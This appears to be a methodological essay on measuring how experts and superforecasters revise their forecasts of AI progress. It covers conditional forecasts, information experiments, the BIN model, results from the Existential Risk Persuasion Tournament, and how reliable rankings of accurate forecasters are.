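Researchers can judge the size of a revision much better if they know which evidence caused it, but two survey waves rarely show that. LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 0.20 of a level between the summer of 2025 and the following spring. In those nine months, they could read about new models, try them at work, talk to colleagues and look up the panel's earlier forecasts. They all lived through the same period, so there was no comparison group that had missed a particular model or test result. Timing is also weak evidence, because an expert who answers the day after a major release may have been changing their mind since the winter.

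### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Researchers can ask members beforehand how they would react to a particular event. The answer is a conditional forecast, a probability stated now for the case that something else happens. Suppose a member gives a 20% chance that AI will transform some industry by 2040. She would say 40% if an AI system reaches a certain milestone by the end of next year and 15% if none does, and she gives the milestone a 20% chance. Her answers cohere, because the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their chances, equals her present forecast:

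0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%

If she had said 25% for the case without the milestone, the average would be 28%, and she would have to raise her present forecast or change one of the other numbers.

Now suppose an AI system reaches the milestone, and she answers 30% in the next wave.

| Scale | First forecast | Promised forecast | Actual forecast | Share of the promised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
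| Probability | 20% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Log odds | −1.39 | −0.41 | −0.85 | 55% |

On either scale, she moved only about half as far as she had said she would. The results on the two scales can differ more when probabilities are small. A member who starts at 1%, says they would move to 20% and then answers 10% has moved 47% of the stated distance in percentage points but 75% in log odds.

If a panel member said she would answer 40% once an AI system reached a milestone, but then answers 30%, she may have given the evidence too little weight. But her 40% was an average over all the circumstances in which the milestone might be reached. An answer of 30% could be right if the system used a shortcut that is useless elsewhere, or if governments tightened the rules in the same year. She may also have misjudged how she would react, or answered carelessly in either survey wave. Even a rational member's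 answers should match the ones she predicted only on average, so researchers need many milestones as well as many members.

Giving a conditional forecast can also affect the later answer, because a member who remembers saying 40% may repeat it to seem consistent. A panel could check for this by collecting conditional forecasts from a random half of its members, then comparing how much the two halves revise their forecasts when the event occurs.

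A conditional forecast shows what a person would conclude from an event, which can differ from what the event would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this as a known flaw when people want to know the effect of a policy. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer rivalry between states, so slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%. This doesn't matter for a test of updating, because a member who gives those two answers has committed herself to a higher forecast if progress turns out to be rapid, whatever the reason.

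Researchers can also use a member's conditional forecasts to calculate how much an outcome should change her view of which path AI is on, without asking her for the revision. In the same wave, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to be $31 billion on the rapid path and $25 billion on the slow one, so the actual figure will be some evidence about the path. Suppose a member holds both forecasts, with a standard deviation of $6 billion around each, considers only these two paths, and gives the rapid one a 20% chance. Losses of $31 billion would be about 1.6 times as likely on the rapid path as on the slow one, so they should raise that chance to 29%.

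### Finding evidence that would matter

Conditional forecasts take time, so a panel should ask about events that would change members' minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find such events. The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. In about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction and named events, at least 10% likely, that would shift it a lot. The team turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters gave one-minute forecasts on all 75, which helped the team choose 13 for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question.

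For each question, respondents gave the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. Their first answers often broke a basic rule of probability. For example, someone who gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 60% chance if it happens, must put the overall chance of extinction at 30% or more, so they can't also put it at 20%. The survey prompted people to correct such answers.

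McCaslin and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. They measured a move from probability p to probability q with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the member who starts at 20%, D is 0.105 if an AI system reaches the milestone and 0.008 if none does. Weighting these by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives the milestone question a value of 0.028. A question that settled the matter would have a value of 0.500, so she expects the milestone question to remove about 5.5% of her uncertainty. A question about an event with a 1% chance of happening would remove only 2.3%, even if the event would raise her forecast to 90%.

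The most informative question in the study asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response. On average, the superforecasters expected the answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. But each question had only seven or eight respondents, so one strong opinion could dominate an average. Every question in the main survey also had at least one respondent who expected to learn little or nothing from it.

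All these numbers are people's predictions of their own reactions. McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how accurate such predictions are and suggest surveying the participants again when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### What would convince experts that AI progress is accelerating?

A smaller pilot could provide an answer sooner. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published conditional forecasts it had collected with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast at some point before 2029.

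The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Threefold acceleration meant effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Condition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
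|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Under this condition, the gap between the medians would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would revise their forecasts. Neither group expected to learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. That result would be impressive, but it would have little value of information because many forecasters already expected it by 2027.

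The groups disagreed much more about the consequences of faster progress. In the pilot, both groups gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event less than 0.5%, while the median expert gave each more than 18%, a gap that even a tenfold acceleration would not have closed.

The conditions concern AI's abilities in 2027, so researchers could soon ask the same 18 people again and see whether their forecasts had moved as they predicted. But METR found signs that the participants had understood the questions differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. If the acceleration occurs and the two groups revise their other forecasts by different amounts, part of the difference may come from what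 each group had assumed the acceleration would mean.

### News that arrives while a survey is open

Occasionally, the timing of news creates something close to an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP's eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question used METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the record for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the record at the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

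On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Researchers could compare members who answered before 8 May with those who answered later. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their forecasts would show the effect of the news. But people who answer in the last four days may be busier or less interested than the rest. If more of them work at AI labs, for instance, they might have given higher forecasts even without METR's result.

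Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting any difference between the two groups in earlier waves. They can also compare the groups on a question that the result shouldn't affect, such as whether AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. A gap there would suggest that the groups differ for other reasons. Sending invitations on randomly chosen dates would help more, because chance would then largely decide who answered before the news.

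The comparison would also be imprecise. If answers arrived evenly over the 22 days, only about 45 of 250 (18%) would come on or after 8 May. With a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about half an hour. Many people answer just before a deadline, which would make the late group larger but perhaps even less typical.

The date of an answer also doesn't show whether the person had seen the news. The record at the end of the year can't be lower than one already set in May, so anyone who answered after 8 May with a forecast below 3.1 hours had probably missed METR's result. Some early respondents may already have known that Mythos was a strong model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may appear some time after a model's release. The comparison might therefore show only the effect of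 METR's number and leave out members' earlier reactions to the model.

The same news can also move people in opposite directions. Someone who had expected the record to be 2 hours in May should expect faster progress after seeing 3.1 hours, while someone who had expected 5 should expect slower progress. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, makes a similar point about a benchmark on which forecasts were too high. It finds little reason for forecasters as a whole to update, but suggests that some individuals should, because people who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts. A panel that compares early and late averages will miss revisions that cancel out, unless it has asked members beforehand what result they expect.

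Forecasts in an earlier survey differed greatly between early and late respondents, and the difference is hard to interpret. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. o3's score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, and later respondents gave much higher forecasts.

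But the early and late respondents were different people, each answering once, and the announcement may have attracted more optimists. The survey's background information on FrontierMath also included o3's score, dated 21 December, so late respondents apparently saw a higher starting figure in the questionnaire itself. Forecasts for RE-Bench also rose, although the survey listed no o3 result for it. This suggests that late respondents were more optimistic in general, but it doesn't show whether o3 was the reason.

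### Showing the evidence to a random half

Researchers can show a piece of evidence to randomly chosen panel members and compare their revisions with everyone else's, instead of waiting for well-timed news. Economists call this an information experiment. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, including in the other news they have seen. For example, half the panel could read a summary of METR's latest result before answering, while the other half reads an equally long text on an unrelated subject.

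A difference between the groups straight after the evidence is shown doesn't prove that anyone's view has changed for long. People may be influenced by a number simply because it is in front of them, or guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The researchers should therefore ask the question again in a later wave, without repeating the evidence. Even then, the difference between the groups can shrink for opposite reasons, as in these invented results.

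| What happens | Group | Change straight afterwards | Change a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect fades | Saw the evidence | +6 points | +3 points |
| | Did not see it | +1 point | +1 point |
| The news spreads | Saw the evidence | +6 points | +6 points |
| | Did not see it | +1 point | +4 points |

In both cases, the difference between the groups falls from 5 points to 2. In the first, half of the revision was a momentary response. In the second, the revision lasted, but the other group read the news elsewhere and revised too. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing each group with its own starting point and by asking in the later wave who has seen the result since.

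Lasting effects are also harder to detect than immediate ones, because answers vary more over a month than within one sitting. If revisions over a month have a standard deviation of 19 points, a comparison of 130 members with 130 others has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so a lasting effect of 2 points would probably go undetected. If the standard deviation within one sitting is 8 points, the margin for the immediate effect is about 2 points.

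Information experiments are also harder to run on AI experts, because many of them will have already seen any important evidence, and the experiment would measure only the effect of reminding them. Researchers could ask beforehand who knows the result, or use evidence that few people have read. METR could even show a result to a random half of the panel the day before publishing it. But an information experiment measures only the effect of seeing a particular text. It can't explain why LEAP's experts became more impressed by AI over the previous nine months, because nobody controlled what they read during that time.

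### What people say changed their minds

The most direct approach is to ask people why they gave a forecast. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of written reasons from LEAP members to describe the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress. Such reasons can show that someone misread a question or relied on an outdated fact, which would be hard to detect from the forecast alone.

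They are less useful for measuring how much a fact moved a forecast. In the ninth wave, members forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves. A researcher who only counted references to companies' restraint would find them on both sides and could not tell which way the evidence had pushed the median.

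A member's reason for a forecast may also not explain why she revised it. She might justify an answer of 30% by writing that AI still can't manage long projects, although she has believed that for years. To explain a change, researchers have to ask what is different since the last wave. Even a sincere answer may be wrong, because people can easily attribute a gradual change to one memorable event. LEAP's prizes for well-argued reasons may also encourage members to choose the most persuasive explanation over the truest one.

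Researchers can check some of these explanations against other data. If a member says that METR's result of 8 May raised her forecast, but she had already submitted the higher forecast on 2 May, she must be mistaken. Researchers can also combine written reasons with an information experiment. If members who saw a result mention it far more often than the others but don't revise their forecasts any more on average, they are probably using it to justify forecasts they would have given anyway.

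### When both sides know the evidence

People who know the same facts and have heard each other's arguments can still make different forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views of AI's risks worked together to find the questions behind their disagreement. The eight superforecasters in the conditional-trees study had already taken part in this long exchange, yet their average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 0.25%, compared with 16.8% among 11 experts from the project's list of candidates. These averages don't show how much anyone had changed their forecast, but a large gap remained after the discussion.

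The two sides also expected the same event to change their estimates by different amounts. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would shut many people out of bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. On average, superforecasters said this would multiply their estimate of the extinction risk by 13.4, while experts said it would multiply theirs by 1.9. Multiplying each group's average estimate by its factor gives a rough idea of what its new estimate would be.

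| Group | Forecast now | Forecast after the event | Change in points | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 3.4% | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Experts | 16.8% | 31.9% | +15.1 | +0.8 |

Whether the event would bring the two groups closer together depends on the scale. In percentage points, the experts would move about five times as far as the superforecasters, and the gap between the groups would widen from 17 points to 29. In log odds, the superforecasters would move about three times as far as the experts, and the gap would narrow. The experts' forecast was 67 times the superforecasters' before the event and would be nearly 10 times theirs after it.

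Some evidence might even push the groups in opposite directions. One question was whether specialists would agree by 2030 that people could cheaply create a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction. If they did, the superforecasters would nearly double their forecast of extinction from AI, while the experts would lower theirs by about a fifth. With only four to six experts per question, the difference may be noise, but the two reactions could both be reasonable. One person might see such a pathogen as a weapon for a dangerous AI, while another might see it as something that could wipe out humanity before AI could.

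McCaslin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the adversarial collaboration and their own study. People who worried less about AI tended to find concrete harms most informative. Those who worried more tended to prefer questions about advanced abilities, or about whether researchers had managed to align AI, that is, make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. The researchers suggest that this may reflect different expectations of how hard alignment will be, since sceptics tend to see it as a technical problem like others that people have solved. Someone with that view would treat the failure of a promising alignment method as a setback, while someone who thinks alignment may be impossible would treat it as a serious warning. Both can believe the same report and apply Bayes' theorem correctly, yet revise their forecasts by different amounts.

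Each member's own conditional forecast is a fairer standard for judging a revision than the panel's average, because it includes that person's view of what the evidence would mean. The average revision isn't necessarily right, and a member who revises less than others may not be stubborn. Researchers can use the conditional forecasts to check whether members changed their minds as much as they said they would, even if no one's view of the evidence was correct.

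## Finding the forecasters who update well

A panel member can revise her forecast exactly as far as she said she would and still move away from the truth. Suppose some news takes her from 30% to 60%. Her Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.16 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.09 to 0.36 if it doesn't. One outcome proves little about her updating, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time. Researchers can measure how often and how far people update as soon as the forecasts come in, but they need many questions with known outcomes to find out who updates accurately.

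### Small, frequent changes

The American intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015 included hundreds of such questions. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used 481 of them, mostly about world politics, to study 515 people who forecast alone and had revised their answers on at least ten questions. Half the questions stayed open for 81 days or less, and people could revise whenever they liked.

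The team measured how many different forecasts each person made per question, how large the changes were, and how often they re-entered the old forecast. Someone who answers 25%, confirms 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made three forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 points. The team measured these habits on a random half of each person's questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. The table shows the predicted Brier scores for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each habit. These scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of LEAP's scores, and lower scores are better.

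| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that confirm the old forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The most accurate people made frequent, small changes and rarely resubmitted the same forecast. People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but ended up much more accurate, presumably because they kept taking in news. They also clicked on more of the news links the organisers provided.

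Forecasters would have scored worse if they had shrunk their revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecast as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes made the scores up to 4% worse, while larger ones improved them by about 0.3%. By this measure people updated slightly too little, yet Augenblick and Rabin's movement test showed too much movement on average in the same forecasts. Both can be true if people move back and forth before reaching a final forecast that is still too cautious.

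The organisers had also given a random half of the forecasters an hour of training in probability, which improved accuracy by 8 to 10% and made the average change to a forecast 12% smaller. The training taught people to begin with how often similar events had happened, which gives a better first estimate, but it didn't tell them to make small changes.

These habits appeal to an AI panel because it can observe them years before most outcomes are known. They are also very stable. When each person's questions were split in half, the number of forecasts per question correlated at 0.98 between the halves, the size of changes at 0.79, and accuracy at 0.75. But LEAP decides when its members answer, so it can't learn much from how often they do. It can still use the size of their changes, though this partly measures response error. If a member's belief never changes but each answer typically misses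 that belief by 8 points, the average change will be about 9 points. A large average change may therefore reflect a poor first forecast, overreaction or carelessness.

### Less noise, less bias or more information

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used outcomes from the same tournament to work out why some groups forecast better than others. Their BIN model, named after those three components, can be illustrated with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who has seen the first toss says 50% if it landed heads and 0% if it landed tails, so each forecast occurs half the time. A forecaster who has mistaken a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss also gives each forecast half the time.

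The two forecasters' answers are equally spread out and have the same average, so nobody could tell the forecasters apart by their forecasts alone. Over many rounds, though, only the answers of the forecaster who saw the right coin go up and down with the outcome. In the model, variation that follows the outcome is information, and variation that doesn't is noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, as when someone who has seen neither toss believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and says 36% instead of 25%.

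For real events, the model imagines a hidden quantity Z\* that adds up everything pushing towards or against the event, which happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* has a variance of 1. Each forecaster forms an impression Z of this quantity, and

bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. This assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them. Z and Z\* can't be observed, so the model estimates the three components from a group's forecasts and the outcomes of many questions. It then calculates how much each component contributes to the difference in Brier scores between two groups. Because the effect of one component depends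 on the other two, the model changes them one at a time in every possible order and averages the results.

Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Superforecasters, who by then worked in teams, scored much better than two other groups.

| Superforecasters compared with | From less noise | From less bias | From more information | Total improvement |
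|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams with training | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 33.3% |
| Untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% | 46.6% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage in each row. Under the model, superforecasters were almost certainly less noisy and better informed, but there is only a 73% chance that they were less biased than the trained teams, and a 90% chance that they were less biased than the untrained individuals. The second row also mixes the effects of talent, training and teamwork.

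"Noise" in the BIN model includes much more than response error. A member who trusts an irrelevant clue will give the same answer if the panel asks again a week later, so a retest would show no response error. But the model would count the clue's whole effect as noise, because the clue has nothing to do with the outcome. The model also treats overconfidence as noise. The result therefore doesn't show that superforecasters would be especially consistent in a retest.

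The model also doesn't show that these forecasters update well, because it describes their forecasts at one moment, not how they arrived at them. It describes whole groups, and Satopää and colleagues say that estimating the three components for each person would take significant technical advances, so a panel can't yet use it to pick out individuals. The model also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Forecasts for different questions in the tournament had an average correlation of only 0.12, which their simulations suggest is harmless. But they warn that a subject like macroeconomics, where one process drives many outcomes, would need a different model. AI benchmarks would probably need one too.

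A panel can reduce noise without identifying which forecasters update well. In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues find that simply averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by cancelling noise.

### A tournament that has begun to resolve

The closest thing to such evidence on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published with a longer study in September 2025.

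Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual participants did no better than simple forecasts that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation.

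The scores are equal overall, but they differ widely between subjects. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
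| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In each of these examples, the experts expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, so they looked like the better forecasters of AI and the worse forecasters of climate technology. A study of either subject alone would have found that one group was clearly better.

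The institute also looked at whether accurate participants held particular views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, which is useful evidence against the idea that good forecasters as a group are alarmed, or that they are unworried. There could still be a weak relationship. Even if all 169 people answered every question, each correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.15, and luck in participants' scores on the 38 questions makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

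### How LEAP's early forecasts compare with events

LEAP has only begun to produce outcomes to compare with its forecasts, and some of the most striking comparisons are complicated. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, members forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The question asks for the best score, so the final answer for 2026 can't be lower than 33%, whatever models score on later problem sets.

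According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, that set contained 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When members answered, the four best models had solved one each, covering three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three. Scores on such a small set vary a lot by chance, and the best score is likely to be a lucky one. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten equally good models each tried a different set, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 40%. The experts were still too low, but part of their error may have come from forecasting a typical system's score instead of the best one.

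The median expert forecast a score of 75% on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier, at the end of 2030. Epoch AI puts the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%, up from 2% before o3. After that rise in about a year, 75% by 2030 looks low. The experts' forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 also looks low, because the time horizon had nearly reached it by May.

Not every forecast of AI has been too low. In the *AI 2025 Forecasts* survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, but it was 12.6 points too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The survey's respondents were a different group from LEAP's experts, and presumably included many people who follow AI benchmarks closely.

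Outcomes can also be disputed. LEAP members forecast when AI would beat a 2024 superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters, who had been the most doubtful about AI in the 2022 tournament, therefore expected this soonest. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a later post by the institute, reports that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disagrees in *Not So Fast*, saying that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, although it admits that the sample is small. Being indistinguishable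 from the baseline isn't the same as beating it, so the members who said 2028 haven't yet been proved right or wrong.

### Why a fast year flatters the optimists

The institute says it is excited to identify the members who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and to see what else they believe. The most accurate members on that question will be those who gave high forecasts. Some may have studied how models learn to program, while others may expect fast progress in everything and would have given a high forecast for any benchmark.

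Suppose fast and slow years for AI are equally likely, and nobody can tell which is coming. A careful member gives 50% to each of 20 possible advances and scores 0.25 whatever happens. An enthusiast gives 80% to each and scores 0.04 on every advance that happens and 0.64 on every one that doesn't. For the enthusiast to beat the careful member, at least 14 of the advances must happen. If the advances are unrelated, the chance of that is 6%.

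Now suppose each advance has an 80% chance of happening in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow one. Each still has a 50% chance overall, and the careful member's forecasts are still the best anyone could make. But the enthusiast now wins 46% of the time, because he nearly always wins in a fast year. Adding more questions of the same kind brings this closer to 50%, because they only show more precisely whether the panel's single year was fast or slow.

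A panel can partly allow for this by checking whether members gave higher probabilities to the advances that happened than to those that didn't. Suppose two members each give an average of 60% to ten advances, five of which happen. One says 60% every time and scores 0.26. The other says 80% for the five that happen and 40% for the five that don't, and scores 0.10. They were equally optimistic on average, so the kind of year can't explain the difference. This comparison would also give some credit to a sceptic who picked out the few advances that happened in a slow year.

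### How many questions a ranking needs

Even without a shared trend, a ranking based on a handful of questions is mostly luck. In the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, people's average scores on two halves of their questions correlated at 0.75, with about 56 questions in each half. A standard formula from test theory converts this into the reliability for other numbers of questions:

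reliability with n questions = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single question, here about 0.05. So lasting differences between people explain only 5% of the variation in scores on one question. They explain 21% after five questions and 52% after 20. The forecasters had chosen different questions, so these figures are approximate.

If panel members are ranked on five questions, someone in the top half has a 57% chance of being in the top half again on the next five, which is little better than a coin toss. In a panel of 300, about five of the 30 people in the top tenth would stay there, compared with three if the ranking were random.

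AI questions make this worse. Suppose skill still explains 5% of the variation in scores on a single question, but a general expectation of fast progress explains another 20%, helping in fast years and hurting equally in slow ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a member in the top half after one fast year has these chances of being in the top half again a year later.

| Questions per year | Unrelated questions | AI questions, next year also fast | AI questions, next year slow |
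|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 71% | 38% |
| 20 | 67% | 84% | 33% |

Skill explains only 17% of the differences in members' average scores on 20 AI questions, compared with 52% on 20 questions about unrelated subjects. The AI ranking still looks very stable during a run of fast years, and with 20 questions a year it looks more stable than the ranking for unrelated subjects. When a slow year comes, most of the leaders fall into the bottom half. The 20% figure is invented, and a panel could estimate the real one only after seeing both fast and slow years.

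### Should accuracy about 2026 count for 2040?

A policymaker who wants a forecast for 2040 might still treat the people who were right about 2026 as the best guide available. This helps only if their accuracy reflects a lasting ability that also applies to questions 14 years ahead. Their 2040 forecasts must also differ from the rest of the panel's, or giving them more weight won't change the result.

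The tournament results give some support to the idea that forecasting skill lasts, provided that people answer dozens of varied questions. It is much less clear whether that skill carries over to distant dates. Reducing noise should help at any distance, since irrelevant clues are no more useful for 2040 than for next month. Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction contributed more to trained teams' advantage over untrained ones 30 to 60 days before the outcome than it did closer to the outcome. But two months is far shorter than 14 years. Someone who follows benchmark results closely may predict next year's scores very well but have no special insight into how governments, companies and workers will respond to AI over a decade.

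The near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament suggest that giving accurate forecasters more weight might hardly change a long-term forecast. Suppose that forecasts for 2040 have a standard deviation of 30 points and correlate at 0.1 with measured accuracy. The average forecast of the most accurate quarter of a 300-member panel would then differ from the panel's average by about 4 points. That is less than the margin of error for those 75 people's average, which is nearly 7 points.

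A better argument for listening to people who expected a fast year is that a fast year is evidence for the view of AI that predicted it. This holds even if they had no forecasting skill and held that view on a hunch. Suppose a fast year had an 80% chance under one theory and a 20% chance under another, and a reader thought the two theories equally plausible. After a fast year, the reader should favour the first theory by four to one. If the first theory implies a 60% chance of some event by 2040 and the second implies 20%, the reader's forecast should rise from 40% to 52%.

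But panel members can make the same calculation. If those who held the second theory have already raised their forecasts because of the fast year, a policymaker who gives them less weight for having been wrong partly counts that year twice. The policymaker could instead apply the new weights to the forecasts members made before the year began, or use their latest forecasts without reweighting them.

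The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test when its next questions resolve in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on the earlier ones, which would show whether skill at forecasting two or three years ahead carries over to eight.
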